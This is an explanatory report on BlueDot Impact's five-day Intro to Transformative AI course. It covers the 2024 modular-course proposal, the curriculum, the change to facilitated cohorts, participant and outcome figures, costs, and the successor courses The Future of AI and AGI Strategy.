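# BlueDot Impact's five-day Intro to Transformative AI course: design, participant numbers and results

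## Why BlueDot proposed a separate introductory course

Intro to Transformative AI was a free five-day online course that BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that trains people to work on AI safety, first ran on 2–6 December 2024. AI safety is the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes society on a scale often compared with the Industrial Revolution. BlueDot intended the course as a first step before its two longer, part-time courses. One covers AI alignment, the technical work of making AI systems do what people intend, and the other AI governance, the laws, policies and institutions around AI.

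BlueDot began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge, according to BlueDot Impact's *About us*. Newcomers often could not follow the technical papers and stopped coming, so the organisers created a structured course called AGI Safety Fundamentals. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most tasks. In August 2022 the team behind the course founded BlueDot Impact to work only on courses. By 2024 they ran their AI courses under the name AI Safety Fundamentals.

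People who do this kind of work often describe it as a funnel, a series of stages from first hearing of a field to working in it, with fewer people at each stage. The share who go on from one stage to the next is the conversion rate. For example, BlueDot's LinkedIn adverts for its June 2024 alignment course cost £7.54 per thousand showings, £1.67 per click, £75.83 per application and £227.59 per accepted application (Jones, 2024, *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*). That works out to about 30,000 showings, 136 clicks and three applications for each application accepted.

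### The core courses and their problems

In September 2024 the two core courses had the same structure. Participants spent four weeks on an icebreaker and introductory material about AI, four weeks on the course's own subject and five weeks on a project, at about five hours a week. BlueDot placed them in cohorts of five to eight, which usually met weekly for a discussion led by a facilitator. A new round started roughly every four months. People applied through a form on the website, and those whom staff accepted waited for the next round to begin.

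Adam Jones, who worked on the alignment course, published *Modular AI Safety courses proposal* on BlueDot Impact's blog on 16 September 2024. While designing a new course on AI regulation, he realised that he was rewriting the introductory sessions yet again, and that many of the people he wanted on the new course had already taken them. He proposed splitting the courses into modules. BlueDot Impact warned in the post, "This is a proposal, not a plan!", and added that it might not go ahead with any of it.

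Several of the problems Jones listed concerned people who never started. Someone who applied at the wrong moment could wait about three months (it had once been about a year), and by then their enthusiasm might have faded. A course of about three months was also a lot to ask of someone who was unsure. Other groups that ran BlueDot's courses had some evidence that one long course attracted fewer sign-ups than two shorter ones, though Jones gave no numbers and said BlueDot could easily test it. The application form also put people off, since only about half of those who reached it from a LinkedIn advert applied. Jones didn't expect everyone who found an open course to take it, but he thought more than half would.

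Selection limited how many people could start, and he thought staff would judge borderline applicants better after seeing how they responded to the first sessions.

The other reasons concerned people already on the courses. Many participants took both, and Jones estimated that the two shared almost two-thirds of their content, though he said the exact overlap was debatable because participants could do a different project each time. Some complained about the repetition, and others hesitated to apply for a second course because of it. Staff had to review feedback and update readings for two sets of very similar sessions. A long course also made it more likely that illness or a work crisis would interrupt someone's participation. Those affected were reluctant to defer because the next round was three months away and they would have to repeat what they had already done, so some continued with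 poor attendance and others never came back.

### The design Jones proposed

The new course would replace the first two or three taught sessions of both core courses, making them shorter. Jones described it as effectively a MOOC (massive open online course). It would have five self-paced sessions and no facilitator, with extra readings and exercises to make up for the missing discussions. Anyone could join without applying. Ideally, visitors could open the first session's readings without registering, then sign up later to save their progress and do the exercises. Students would pass each session by completing assignments, with multiple-choice questions and short written answers that other students or a language model would grade. They would have their own Slack or Discord community, and the main AI Safety Fundamentals workspace would remain limited to people on the core courses.

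| Session | Closest existing material | What students should be able to do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. How do we build AI systems? | First half of alignment session 1 | Define basic terms such as weights, parameters and neurons; explain roughly how gradient descent (many small corrections to a model's internal numbers) trains a neural network; describe the structure of a large language model and its base and fine-tuning stages; explain why compute, data and algorithms matter |
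| 2. What AI systems are people building, and why? | Second half of alignment session 1 | Define TAI; understand the economic and other incentives for building it; describe recent advances; explain arguments about how and when it might arrive |
| 3. Risks of AI | Governance session 3 | List present and near-term harms; understand one case in detail; describe how risks might grow as systems improve; explain how TAI might threaten humanity's existence; evaluate scenarios for these risks |
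| 4. Benefits of AI | Governance session 2 | Imagine a good future with AI; explain its possible benefits; weigh claims about benefits and risks critically |
| 5. What is AI safety | Mostly new, with some overlap with alignment session 2 | Describe the field's main areas, including alignment, moral philosophy, competence, governance and regulation; choose next steps that suit their background |

The last aim in the table matters for the funnel because students who finished the introductory course would have two or three courses to choose from, and the fifth session would help them pick one.

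Jones also wanted to make the project phase a separate course. He hoped that easier entry would lead more people to complete projects overall, and that those who chose a separate project course would be keener and do better work. He called both claims "highly speculative" and said BlueDot had no clear evidence for them. Fewer people might also go on from a core course to a project if the two were separate. He rated the separate project course as slightly less valuable and less certain than the introductory course, and noted that BlueDot could introduce one without the other.

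Jones worried mostly about the introductory course's scale, which was also its main attraction. In its *Case for Support* a few months earlier, BlueDot Impact had asked donors for $5 million to train thousands of decision-makers over two years. Jones asked whether the website and staff could cope with ten times as many students. BlueDot had just hired a software engineer and could fall back on a stripped-down version of the website. It had never run a MOOC, so he couldn't say how much work the course would bring. If it brought too much, BlueDot could reintroduce an application process.

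Whether to include facilitation was harder to decide. Jones thought it was right to leave it out of a course meant to bring in many people, but acknowledged that students probably benefit from discussing the ideas. If BlueDot added facilitators, it would need applications again to limit student numbers. He suggested two compromises. BlueDot could offer facilitation to a few especially impressive students, though he thought this would add a lot of complexity, or students could take turns leading discussions.

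Employers and others trusted BlueDot's graduates because BlueDot selected them, and a certificate open to anyone might weaken that trust. The assignments would also be easy to cheat on, though Jones suspected that cheating might take more effort than doing the course. As a check, he considered an interview, a supervised exam or a small project of under four hours. He thought that issuing no certificate would probably be a mistake, because some of the students BlueDot's marketing attracted cared about having one. He preferred to make clear what each certificate meant.

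### The reasons against BlueDot's own data

BlueDot published unusually frank reviews of its courses, so readers can check much of this. The complaint about selection has the best support. Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, compared participants whom staff had rated "strong yes" at the application stage with the other participants. Of the "strong yes" group, 14% submitted a high-quality project, against 12% of the others, and 28% missed at most one session, against 30%. Facilitators singled out the "strong yes" group more often (11% against 5%), so the ratings had some value. Jones also looked up a few rejected applicants and concluded that BlueDot should probably have accepted them. However, the comparison covers only people whom BlueDot accepted, so it does not show how the clear rejections would have fared. The process was also time-consuming.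 Jones (2024), in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, described several days of reading more than a thousand applications, even with AI helping to score them.

The form looks like a smaller obstacle than the proposal implies. On the June figures, LinkedIn adverts yielded one application for about every 45 clicks. If half of those who reached the form applied, about 43 of those 45 people left before reaching it. This estimate is rough, because Jones didn't say which round his "half" came from and BlueDot Impact found the platforms' conversion tracking poor. Jones thought that the text of the adverts was weak and that the web pages behind them needed work. BlueDot Impact did get cheaper clicks from new adverts with technical references, paying $1.31 to $1.49 per click, against $2.14 for its best advert from March. An open first session might still have kept some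 of the 43, since they could have started reading straight away.

It is less clear that these were the people BlueDot most needed. On the March course, about 60% of accepted participants had come through a recommendation. Those who came from LinkedIn adverts dropped out at a rate of 33%, compared with an average of 17%, and none produced a high-quality project. Jones cautioned that there were very few of them. In June, however, BlueDot judged its LinkedIn applicants slightly better than those from other sources, and by August paid marketing supplied about 15% of accepted applicants for the governance course, according to BlueDot Impact's *Learnings from advertising on LinkedIn, Twitter & Politico (AI Governance)*.

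The reviews contain little evidence on whether waiting was a problem. The gap between the application deadline and the first discussion session had already shrunk from 20 days in March to 15 in June, so the long waits fell on people who had just missed a round. In March, 93% of participants who confirmed a place attended their icebreaker session, so few lost interest at that late stage. It is unknown how many had given up earlier, or never applied because the start date was too far off. Jones counted 1,052 requests to switch cohorts on that one course, which suggests that people's plans changed a lot and gives some indirect support for making deferral easier.

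The evidence that long courses lose people is mixed. In June, 67% of participants attended session 8, down from 71% in March, and Jones suspected that an extra week of teaching caused the drop. The comparison is shaky because BlueDot Impact had gone from seven learning sessions to eight between the two rounds, so session 8 was a project session in March but a learning session in June. The 71% also doesn't match the July figures in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024), which were 74% for session 7, the last learning session, and 54% for session 8. In October, Jones did not explain the difference.

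In the same July figures, attendance fell by one point between sessions 6 and 7, then by 20 points when the projects began and BlueDot reshuffled the cohorts. In June BlueDot kept cohorts together and gave out templates and sample projects. The share of participants who submitted a project rose from 36% to 50%, even though the course was a week longer. Jones published this result on 30 October, six weeks after the proposal, and wasn't certain which change had caused the rise. But length alone can't explain why people dropped out, and how BlueDot handled the move into projects probably mattered more.

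The main risk in the design was giving up cohorts. In July, Jones had compared his 74% completion rate with the usual rates for online courses, which he put at 2–15% for courses of eight weeks. A self-paced MOOC would be the kind of course that has those lower rates. For every 100 people on a cohort course, 74 reached the last learning session. If the MOOC drew the tenfold intake he was planning for, 1,000 people would start it and, at the usual rates, 20 to 150 would finish. It would produce more finishers than the cohort course only if more than about 7% completed it. That seems achievable, since five sessions are easier to finish than eight weeks, but the gain in finishers would be much smaller than the tenfold rise in intake.

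Three days before the proposal, BlueDot Impact published a summary of interviews with participants in its June course. Almost all of them were very busy, which fits the case for a shorter course. Many had taken the governance course or meant to apply for it, so the repetition was a problem. But most said that learning in a group kept them motivated, and almost everyone did the required reading, often out of a sense of duty to their cohort or to BlueDot's staff. The interviewers also invited people who had dropped out, but none replied, so they heard only from people the format had worked for.

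In interviews, most participants said they asked AI models to explain difficult concepts. The explanations were sometimes made up, and participants found out only in the discussion session. Beginners on a self-paced course would probably run into this less often, because the introductory material is easier than the papers those participants were struggling with, but they would have no session in which to catch the mistakes.

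## The five-day course as it ran

BlueDot Impact announced the course in *Launching a 5-day Intro to Transformative AI course* on 22 November 2024, just under ten weeks after Jones published his proposal. It invited people to apply for 20 places on the free online course, which would run from 2 to 6 December. Participants would spend three hours a day on it, on a flexible schedule. BlueDot kept the live discussions after all, with an expert leading them in small cohorts. The course would start ten days after the announcement, a much shorter wait than some applicants to the core courses faced.

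BlueDot gave more detail about the daily routine of its Fast-Tracks, five-day versions of its core courses. In the *AI Alignment Fast-Track*, groups of about six met by video call for an hour and a half each day. If the Intro course worked the same way, its 20 participants formed three or four groups and had about an hour and a half a day left for readings and exercises.

### How often it ran

BlueDot does not appear to have published the number of rounds or the date of the last one, but there were probably several. Li-Lian Ang, who also wrote for BlueDot's blog, published a second, undated post, *5-day Intro to Transformative AI course*, that omitted the December dates and offered 20 places "per course". AI Safety Türkiye's newsletter listed the course with rolling applications in about March 2025, as did BlueDot Impact's *Intro to Transformative AI* page in April. None of these sources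 includes a start date for any round.

BlueDot's timetable for the alignment Fast-Track lists a possible second date for the Intro course, 23–27 December 2024, with applications closing on the 19th. The line may be left over from a template, since that week includes Christmas and every other entry in the timetable seems to be for the Fast-Track itself.

In May 2026 BlueDot Impact was still inviting applications for 20 places, in the same words as in April 2025, but the open application page is weak evidence that the course was still running. By July 2026 it had no Intro course on its list and recommended a different course, AGI Strategy, as a starting point.

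An early entry titled *Intro to Transformative AI* on the effective altruism movement's website used BlueDot's own description of the course, with facilitated discussions and 20 places per course. In 2025 the site had an AI-generated description under the same title that presented the course as self-paced and open to anyone. This is misleading because it matches the course Jones proposed rather than the one BlueDot ran.

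### The curriculum

BlueDot Impact's *Intro to Transformative AI* outlines five units, each with readings and exercises. The table below lists the required readings and videos, with BlueDot's estimates of how long they take. The reading list dates from after the first round of the course, since the optional readings in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4* include *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper from January 2025.

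| Unit | Time | Required readings and videos |
|---|---|---|
| 1. How AI systems work | 1 h 50 min | Large Language Models explained briefly; How Does AI Learn?; Intro to Large Language Models; The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy |
| 2. What AI systems are people building, and why? | 1 h 20 min | The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence; Why are people building AI systems?; How Fast is AI Improving?; Beyond Chat: AI Agent Demo; From GPT-4 to AGI: Counting the OOMs; Prophecies of the Flood |
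| 3. The Promise of AI | 1 h 20 min | Machines of Loving Grace; The costs of caution; Moore's Law for Everything; Frontier AI: capabilities and risks; From AGI to Superintelligence |
| 4. The Risks of AI | 1 h 20 min | Deadly by Default; What risks does AI pose?; Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning; What failure looks like |
| 5. Contributing to AI safety | 1 h 10 min | Career Review: Technical AI Safety; Career profile: AI governance and policy; Alignment careers guide; Beyond the Intro to Transformative AI course; 80,000 Hours Job board; Being the (Pareto) Best in the World |

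The required material takes seven hours, an average of 84 minutes a day. That would just about fit alongside a 90-minute discussion on every day but the first, but it leaves little time for the exercises. BlueDot set two exercises in each of at least the first three units. Another 16 readings and videos were optional.

BlueDot Impact's first two units are close to what Jones had planned. The last reading in *Unit 1* covers the "triad" of compute, data and algorithms from his first session. Videos on neural networks and gradient descent were optional. The readings in *Unit 2* cover the reasons for building powerful AI, its recent progress and when TAI might arrive. In one of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that a few more "OOMs" (orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases) in computing power and efficiency could be enough to reach AGI. The most openly sceptical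 title in the unit, *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, was optional, so a participant who did only the required reading could have read the case for fast progress without a full reply to it, unless someone raised one in the discussion.

BlueDot reversed Jones's order for the next two topics, covering benefits on the third day and risks on the fourth, so participants went straight from the risks to the unit on what they could do about them. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3* includes essays by the heads of two leading AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic (*Machines of Loving Grace*) and Sam Altman of OpenAI (*Moore's Law for Everything*).

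BlueDot Impact promised in its short description of the fourth unit to cover everything "from present harms to existential threats". The required readings focus more on existential threats. At least two of the four are about AI systems that pursue goals their makers didn't intend, and only *What risks does AI pose?* has a title that suggests a general survey. Jones had also wanted students to study one case of harm in detail. None of the required titles suggests such a case, though an exercise may have covered it.

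The last unit changed most from Jones's plan. He had intended to survey the field before turning to next steps, but BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5* is almost entirely about careers. Participants would have learned something about alignment and governance from the career guides, but none of the readings is obviously about moral philosophy, which he had also planned to cover.

### How the format differed from the proposal

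The topics stayed fairly close to the proposal, but the format changed. Jones had proposed an open, self-paced course. BlueDot instead ran a facilitated course over a fixed week, asked people to apply and offered 20 places at a time. It does not seem to have given a public reason for the change, though the application process follows from the decision to have facilitators, as Jones had expected.

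Part of the open course remained on the website. By April 2025 anyone could create a free account, study the curriculum on their own and track their progress. This was close to what Jones had in mind, though there is no sign of graded assignments.

BlueDot may also have dropped the idea of a separate online community for these students. In the launch post, it offered participants a place in a community of more than 2,000 people, the number of alumni it gave at the time for all its AI Safety Fundamentals courses, so it probably let them into the main network, though it didn't say so.

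The course BlueDot ran solved only some of the problems Jones had listed. It was short, and people didn't have to wait long for it to start. But they still had to fill in a form, and staff still had to choose whom to admit. With 20 places a round, BlueDot would also have needed many rounds to reach the tenfold increase in students.

The new course didn't end the repetition, because BlueDot doesn't seem to have moved the introductory sessions out of the core courses. In December 2024 the alignment course still had eight weeks of content before the project, according to a participant's blog post, *Blue Dot AI Alignment Course* (2024). The core governance course also kept its introduction. Its opening unit (BlueDot Impact, *Unit 1*) includes all four required readings from the Intro course's first unit, and its next unit (BlueDot Impact, *Unit 2*) includes at least five more readings from the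 Intro course. One of those five is Amodei's essay, which came out in October 2024, so this version of the governance course is later than the proposal.

### What participants could do next

One of the last readings was an article, *Beyond the Intro to Transformative AI course*, in which BlueDot Impact urgently called on participants to start working on the problem. BlueDot cited Anthropic's warning in October 2024 that governments should act on AI policy within eighteen months. It also wrote that AI had beaten humans on all benchmarks, which was an exaggeration. One of its examples was mathematics olympiads, where Google DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal standard that summer, behind the best human contestants.

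BlueDot then described two tracks, alignment and governance. It recommended alignment to people with a strong background in machine learning engineering, people already working on the most advanced AI systems, and people who managed or supported technical safety researchers. It recommended governance to people in AI policy, policy researchers who wanted to move into the field, and technical experts who wanted to apply their knowledge to policy. BlueDot said that there were other ways to contribute and that people with both kinds of expertise were in high demand. It had less to offer people with neither, although a course for beginners might well attract them.

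Participants could apply for "advanced" courses in either track, which BlueDot said ran weekly. These were presumably the Fast-Tracks. Both the alignment Fast-Track and the *AI Governance Fast-Track* required the Intro course "or equivalent". BlueDot suggested the Intro course to people who lacked a basic understanding of machine learning but encouraged anyone who was unsure to apply, so the requirement may not have been strict.

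A Fast-Track ran from Monday to Friday. Each day participants studied alone for two hours and then joined a 90-minute discussion, which could be in the evening. BlueDot put the total at around 15 hours, though this schedule adds up to 17.5. To earn a certificate, participants had to attend all five discussions and finish the required work. Applications closed on the Thursday before the course, and BlueDot decided on them by the Friday. In principle, someone could apply while taking the Intro course and start a Fast-Track the following Monday. The two courses together took about 30 hours by BlueDot's figures, compared with about 40 for the eight taught weeks of a core course.

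BlueDot scheduled eight rounds of the alignment Fast-Track, starting on 6 January 2025, and six of the governance Fast-Track, starting a week later. The last round of each was due to begin on 24 February. The schedule doesn't confirm that every round took place.

The Fast-Tracks had no project phase, but BlueDot scheduled four separate writing weeks for March 2025, a format Jones had mentioned in his proposal as one alternative to the usual projects. BlueDot Impact's *Writing Intensive* was mainly for people who had completed at least one of its AI safety courses. Participants would spend five days writing and publishing an article about something they had learned, following the same daily routine as a Fast-Track. An AI safety expert would give feedback on articles submitted by the deadline. Each round had 20 places, according to the listing *AI Safety Fundamentals*, and the first began on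 3 March, the Monday after the last Fast-Track round. BlueDot therefore offered a version of the modular sequence Jones wanted, with an introduction, a core subject and a piece of independent work, but every module was a facilitated week that people had to apply for.

BlueDot Impact also offered a five-day course for economists, the *Economics of TAI Fast-Track*. It too had 20 places per round, and participants needed a background in economics but not a technical one, according to the listing *Economics of Transformative AI Fast-Track*. The outline starts with current AI systems and projected progress, then covers automation, explosive growth (the possibility that AI could make economies grow many times faster) and how the gains might be distributed. A nine-week version, *Economics of Transformative AI*, had a February 2025 timetable with five weeks of readings and discussions and four weeks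 of project work.

### Accounts of the teaching

No participant or facilitator seems to have published a dated account of the Intro course. The closest is the December 2024 blog post about the first week of the twelve-week alignment course. Its writer found the course well structured and better than expected, and came away "a lot more concerned than I expected", but a week of that course is a poor guide to what five consecutive days were like. BlueDot wrote in its Fast-Track advertising that participants really valued the group discussions compared with studying alone. It gave no figures, and the people it had heard from had all chosen a course with discussions.

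## Participant numbers and stated results

BlueDot does not appear to have published the number of applicants, admissions or completions for the Intro course alone, its average rating, or how many participants went on to another course. BlueDot probably has most of these numbers. According to Erwan (2024), in *2022 AI Alignment Course*, by May 2024 it was tracking attendance at every session through a login, and participants ticked off each reading as they finished it. BlueDot was also used to publishing such figures. Jones reported attendance and project completion for the June 2024 alignment course the month the course ended.

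*AI Safety Collab 2025 Local Organizer Sign-ups Open*, a call from other organisers for local groups to run an eight-week AI safety course, gives in one line a completion rate of 63% and a satisfaction score of 8.9 out of 10 for the organisers' previous work.

Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact General Support* (2024) describes a grant of £3,867,018 over two years, and Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, lists a later one of $25,649,888 over three years. Both grants were for general support, and neither description includes participant numbers. BlueDot's 2025 job adverts give totals, but only for all its courses combined.

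### Counting rounds and places

Advertised places and the number of rounds give a rough estimate of participation. The first round, the only one with firm dates, sets a minimum of 20 places, and a possible round on 23–27 December would bring that to 40. The true total was probably higher, because BlueDot was still taking applications the following spring and had made the course an entry requirement for the Fast-Tracks.

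BlueDot Impact labelled only the December week in the Fast-Track timetable as the Intro course. The other eight weeks, in early 2025, were rounds of the alignment Fast-Track. BlueDot may have run the Intro course in some of those weeks too, but the timetable isn't evidence that it did, so it doesn't support counting them as the missing Intro rounds, which would add 160 places for a total of 200. Adding the places on both courses would also count some people twice, since anyone who took the Intro course to qualify for a Fast-Track would appear in both.

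Twenty places also do not necessarily mean 20 participants. BlueDot may not have filled them all, and some people who accept a place never turn up or leave partway through. It could also have admitted more than 20 if it had enough good applicants and facilitators. The number looks more like standard advertising copy than a count, since BlueDot also used it for its economics and writing courses and kept it on the Intro page for over a year. Any estimate based on places would leave out people who studied the open curriculum on their own.

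### Totals for all of BlueDot's courses

BlueDot has published many totals for the whole organisation. The table includes figures from two job adverts, one online by May 2025 and the other, BlueDot's *Tech Lead*, from September.

| Date | Source | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | BlueDot Impact, review of 2023 | Over 2,000 graduates of its AI safety courses since 2022 |
| June 2024 | BlueDot Impact, *Case for Support* | 2,000 trained so far, 800 of them in 2023; about 3,000 expected in 2024 and 5,000 in 2025 |
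| By May 2025 | BlueDot Impact, job advert | About 5,000 trained since 2022 |
| September 2025 | BlueDot Impact, job advert | Over 5,000 trained since 2022 |
| 2026 | BlueDot Impact, *About us* | 400 in 2022, 900 in 2023, 3,500 in 2024; over 10,000 in all |

The figures on the *About us* page for 2022, 2023 and 2024 add up to 4,800. That is close to the roughly 5,000 in the May 2025 advert, so the 3,500 is probably the number for 2024 alone. By the same figures, BlueDot had trained 1,300 people by the end of 2023, but by March 2024 it was reporting more than 2,000 graduates. Either some 700 people finished a course in less than three months or BlueDot counted in different ways. It doesn't define "trained" or "graduated", or explain how it counts someone who took two courses.

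These totals provide little information about the Intro course. They combine alignment, governance and biosecurity, and BlueDot doesn't say whether it counts people who took the five-day course as trained. Even if it does, the course would be hard to detect in the totals. Its first round had 20 places, equal to about 0.6% of the people BlueDot trained in 2024, and BlueDot's two figures for 2023 differ by 100 people.

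### Claims about graduates' careers

By mid-2025, around 1,000 of BlueDot's graduates, about one in five of the people it had trained, had what BlueDot Impact (2025) called "high-impact jobs", at employers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. BlueDot did not define a high-impact job or explain how it had traced people, and it gave no response rate or comparison group. It used the same figure in both job adverts. In the earlier one, it also said it planned to place 1,000 people in high-impact roles during 2025, so the count should have risen noticeably by September if the plan was working, though BlueDot may not have updated it.

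The bigger difficulty is that a count of where graduates work now includes people who may have worked there before taking the course, such as a graduate at Anthropic. BlueDot wanted such people, and told donors in its *Case for Support* that it had trained technical staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as government policymakers.

BlueDot Impact now states on its homepage that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". This is more specific than the earlier claim because it has a time limit and seems to refer to new jobs, but BlueDot again gives no method or definition. Its current courses take 25 to 40 hours, so if the claim is about them, it concerns much longer programmes than the Intro course.

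#### The 2022 alignment course

BlueDot's best evidence on outcomes is a study by its chief executive, Dewi Erwan, of the 2022 alignment course, which he ran with Jamie Bernardi. They received 450 applications and offered places to 342 people. In May 2024, Erwan compared how many of the 342 were working on AI safety when BlueDot accepted them and about two years later. He based the first figure on their application forms and CVs. For the second, BlueDot searched LinkedIn profiles, websites and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and surveyed alumni in January 2024.

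The number rose from 18 to 123, which Erwan reported as a rise from 5% to 37%, although 123 out of 342 is 36%. Of the 105 additional people, 85 had already said in their applications that they wanted to work on AI safety. Erwan credited the course with helping these 85 find good roles sooner and do more in them. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career. He believed that most of them would not have entered the field without the course, but his conclusion said this of all 20.

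Even by BlueDot's own interpretation, the course changed the direction of at most 20 careers, about 6% of the people it made offers to. The rest of the rise combines the course's effects with changes that would have happened anyway. Erwan noted that there were far more opportunities in AI safety by 2024, which would have raised the number with or without a course. He did not publish the survey's response rate. The searches would have missed people with little online presence, so 123 could be too low, but they may also have included people with only a slight connection to AI safety.

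The denominator is also uncertain, because BlueDot did not know in 2022 who attended the sessions or did the readings. The 342 are people who received an offer, some of whom may never have taken part. If many didn't, the share among participants could be well above 36%.

There was no comparison group. BlueDot could have looked up the 108 applicants to whom it made no offer in the same way, to see how many entered the field without the course. This comparison would probably have overstated the course's effect, since BlueDot presumably turned down the weaker applicants, but it would have been better than nothing. One of BlueDot's founders has written that course organisers can never know what participants would have done otherwise, because people sign up when they are already interested, but this is too pessimistic. If a round of the Intro course had more suitable applicants than places, BlueDot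 could have drawn lots among them and followed up both groups.

When BlueDot shared the study on a forum, its title described people as "having an impact". Readers objected that working on AI safety was not the same as having an impact, and BlueDot changed the wording to "working on AI safety". In the *Case for Support*, a fundraising document published three weeks after the study, BlueDot nevertheless told donors that the 123 people worked in "impactful AI safety roles".

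The 37% figure can't be applied to the Intro course. The 2022 participants had applied for an alignment course, and many already hoped to work in the field, whereas the Intro course was for people at an earlier stage. It was also much shorter, at 15 hours. Its purpose was to lead people to another course, so anyone who later found a job in AI safety would probably have taken at least one more course first, and BlueDot could count the same career as a result of each. A fairer measure would be how many people took a second course because of the Intro course.

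### What the courses cost

BlueDot Impact hasn't published the cost of the Intro course. The nearest figure is for the alignment Fast-Track, which BlueDot says cost "roughly £600 per participant to run". Fast-Track participants could make a voluntary payment at the end. If the Intro course cost the same per participant, a full round of 20 cost about £12,000.

The Fast-Track was expensive next to the core courses, at £40 per hour of a student's time. Erwan put the 2022 alignment course at roughly £440 per student. The cost had reached £1,200 by 2023, when BlueDot redesigned its courses and built its own software, and BlueDot's *Case for Support* forecast a fall to £550 in 2024. A core course in that plan lasted twelve weeks, or about 60 hours, so it would cost about £9 per hour. The comparison is rough, because £550 was a forecast and BlueDot did not explain what either figure included, but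 it suggests that cutting a course to five days did not cut its cost in proportion.

Whether £600 per participant is good value depends on what participants did next. Suppose 20 people take the Intro course at £600 each, or £12,000 in total. If ten go on to another course, BlueDot has paid £1,200 for each of them. If only two go on, it has paid £6,000 for each. If ten go on but eight would have done so anyway, the Intro course has added only two people, again at £6,000 each. The Fast-Tracks' entry requirement would also have inflated the share who went on to another course, because some people who had already decided on a Fast-Track would have taken the Intro course just to qualify.

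The 2022 course's cost per person helped depends heavily on who is counted. At £440 for each of 342 students, the course cost about £150,000. That is about £1,400 for each of the 105 additional people working on AI safety, or £7,500 for each of the 20 whose careers Erwan thought the course had redirected. The second figure would be higher if "most of the 20" meant noticeably fewer. It also leaves out any benefit to the other 85, so the true value for money probably lies between the two.

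### Evidence on one-week courses

With no results from the Intro course, the closest comparison comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways to help others. Its local groups often teach newcomers through an introductory fellowship, which usually involves weekly readings and discussions for six to ten weeks, according to EA Forum's *Introductory fellowship* (2021). An organiser in Hungary split an eight-week fellowship in half, ran the first four sessions in one week, and compared this with four-week versions that met weekly.

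| | Four sessions in one week | Four weekly sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $565.27 | $471.43 |
| Applicants | 25 | 18 |
| Standout attendees | 8 | 6 |
| Cost per applicant | $22.61 | $26.19 |
| Cost per standout attendee | $70.66 | $78.57 |

The one-week version looks slightly cheaper on both measures, but the numbers are very small. With one fewer standout attendee, it would have cost $80.75 per standout attendee, more than the other format. About a third of applicants became standout attendees in both formats, so the small advantage came from spending less to attract each applicant. The organiser said that he was "eyeballing" the results, had not tested them for statistical significance and wouldn't put much weight on them. His marketing had also differed too much between programmes for a reliable comparison.

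His impression was that attendance was somewhat better in the one-week format, though his records were incomplete. He also thought the format was less reliable, because someone whose week went wrong was likely to drop out altogether, when on a weekly course they might have missed only one session. He worried that people would have too little time to think over unfamiliar ideas, and he found the week draining for both participants and organisers. He recommended a free day in the middle for catching up on the reading, which BlueDot's five-day course did not have.

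He recommended the format for university students during holidays, not for professionals, and advised against using it in weeks when students had classes. BlueDot Impact, by contrast, advertised the Fast-Track as something people could do "alongside full-time work or study". Evening and weekend discussions would have helped, but three hours a day is still a lot on top of a job.

Research on formal education is mixed. In a review of intensive university teaching, Arsaelsson (2026) found more studies reporting benefits, such as better grades and fewer failures, than drawbacks, such as superficial learning and burnout. The effects seemed to depend partly on students' motivation and study skills, which is somewhat encouraging for a course that people chose and had to apply for. The evidence on online teaching is less favourable. Studies of community colleges in California and Virginia found lower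 average performance in shortened online courses than in full-semester ones, according to *Fast, Flexible Paths for Students*, a research brief from the University of California, Davis. Those colleges were fitting a semester's course into fewer weeks. The finding is therefore more relevant to the Fast-Tracks, which BlueDot adapted from its longer courses, than to the introductory course, which it planned as five short sessions.

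## The courses that took its place

In 2025 BlueDot launched two new introductions. The Future of AI is a short online course that anyone can take alone, and AGI Strategy is a longer facilitated course for people who want to work on AI safety. By early 2026 the Intro course was no longer running. *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)* (Landes, 2026) listed four current BlueDot courses on 14 February: AGI Strategy, Technical AI Safety, Frontier AI Governance and Biosecurity. The Intro application page still open in May was therefore probably a leftover.

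### The Future of AI

BlueDot does not seem to have published an exact launch date for The Future of AI. BlueDot Impact's *Course website consolidation*, an undated post about merging its websites, says that the course had already launched and that BlueDot had trained 3,500 people. A job advert that was online by May 2025 put the number trained at about 5,000, which suggests the post was written earlier. The course therefore probably started in the first half of 2025, when BlueDot was still taking applications for the Intro course, but BlueDot's totals are too inconsistent to date it more closely.

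The course has no start dates, application or facilitator. Students watch videos, try out AI systems in interactive demos and answer reflection prompts, in one sitting or several. According to the listing *The Future of AI Course*, they learn how today's AI systems work, why very powerful AI could arrive this decade, what that would mean for work and daily life, what the main opportunities and risks are, and how they can help shape AI's development. These topics are close to those of the five sessions Jones had planned.

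An early page for BlueDot Impact's *The Future of AI* gave its length as two hours. By November 2026 BlueDot was advertising it as a 90-minute course, a tenth as long as the Intro course. BlueDot may have cut material or only revised its estimate, since it had earlier told people the course took less than two hours.

This course is the closest BlueDot has come to offering the open course in the proposal it published in September 2024. Anyone can start at once, and those who finish get a certificate. BlueDot also created an online community for them, as Jones had suggested, though people admitted to its other courses, including the Intro course, could also attend the launch (BlueDot Impact's *Future of AI Community Launch*).

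But the course is much smaller than the one Jones described, and 90 minutes leaves little room for five sessions' worth of readings and exercises. BlueDot also doesn't mention graded assignments, so the certificate may show only that someone reached the end. The short length probably reduces the risk to BlueDot's reputation that worried Jones, though, because few employers would mistake the certificate for one from a selective programme.

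The Future of AI is also too short to replace the opening sessions of the core courses, as Jones had intended.

BlueDot has not published how many people have started or finished the course. The course page, BlueDot Impact's *The Future of AI*, invites visitors to "Join thousands who care", but that is advertising and could refer to BlueDot's whole community. The organisation-wide total of more than 10,000 people probably excludes these students, because BlueDot Impact describes the courses those people took as cohort-based. A local group in Dubai advertised an in-person course based on BlueDot's (AI Safety UAE's *The Future of AI*), which is a small sign of interest. Completion figures would be useful because this course is the closest BlueDot has come to testing Jones's idea that an open course could reach far more people.

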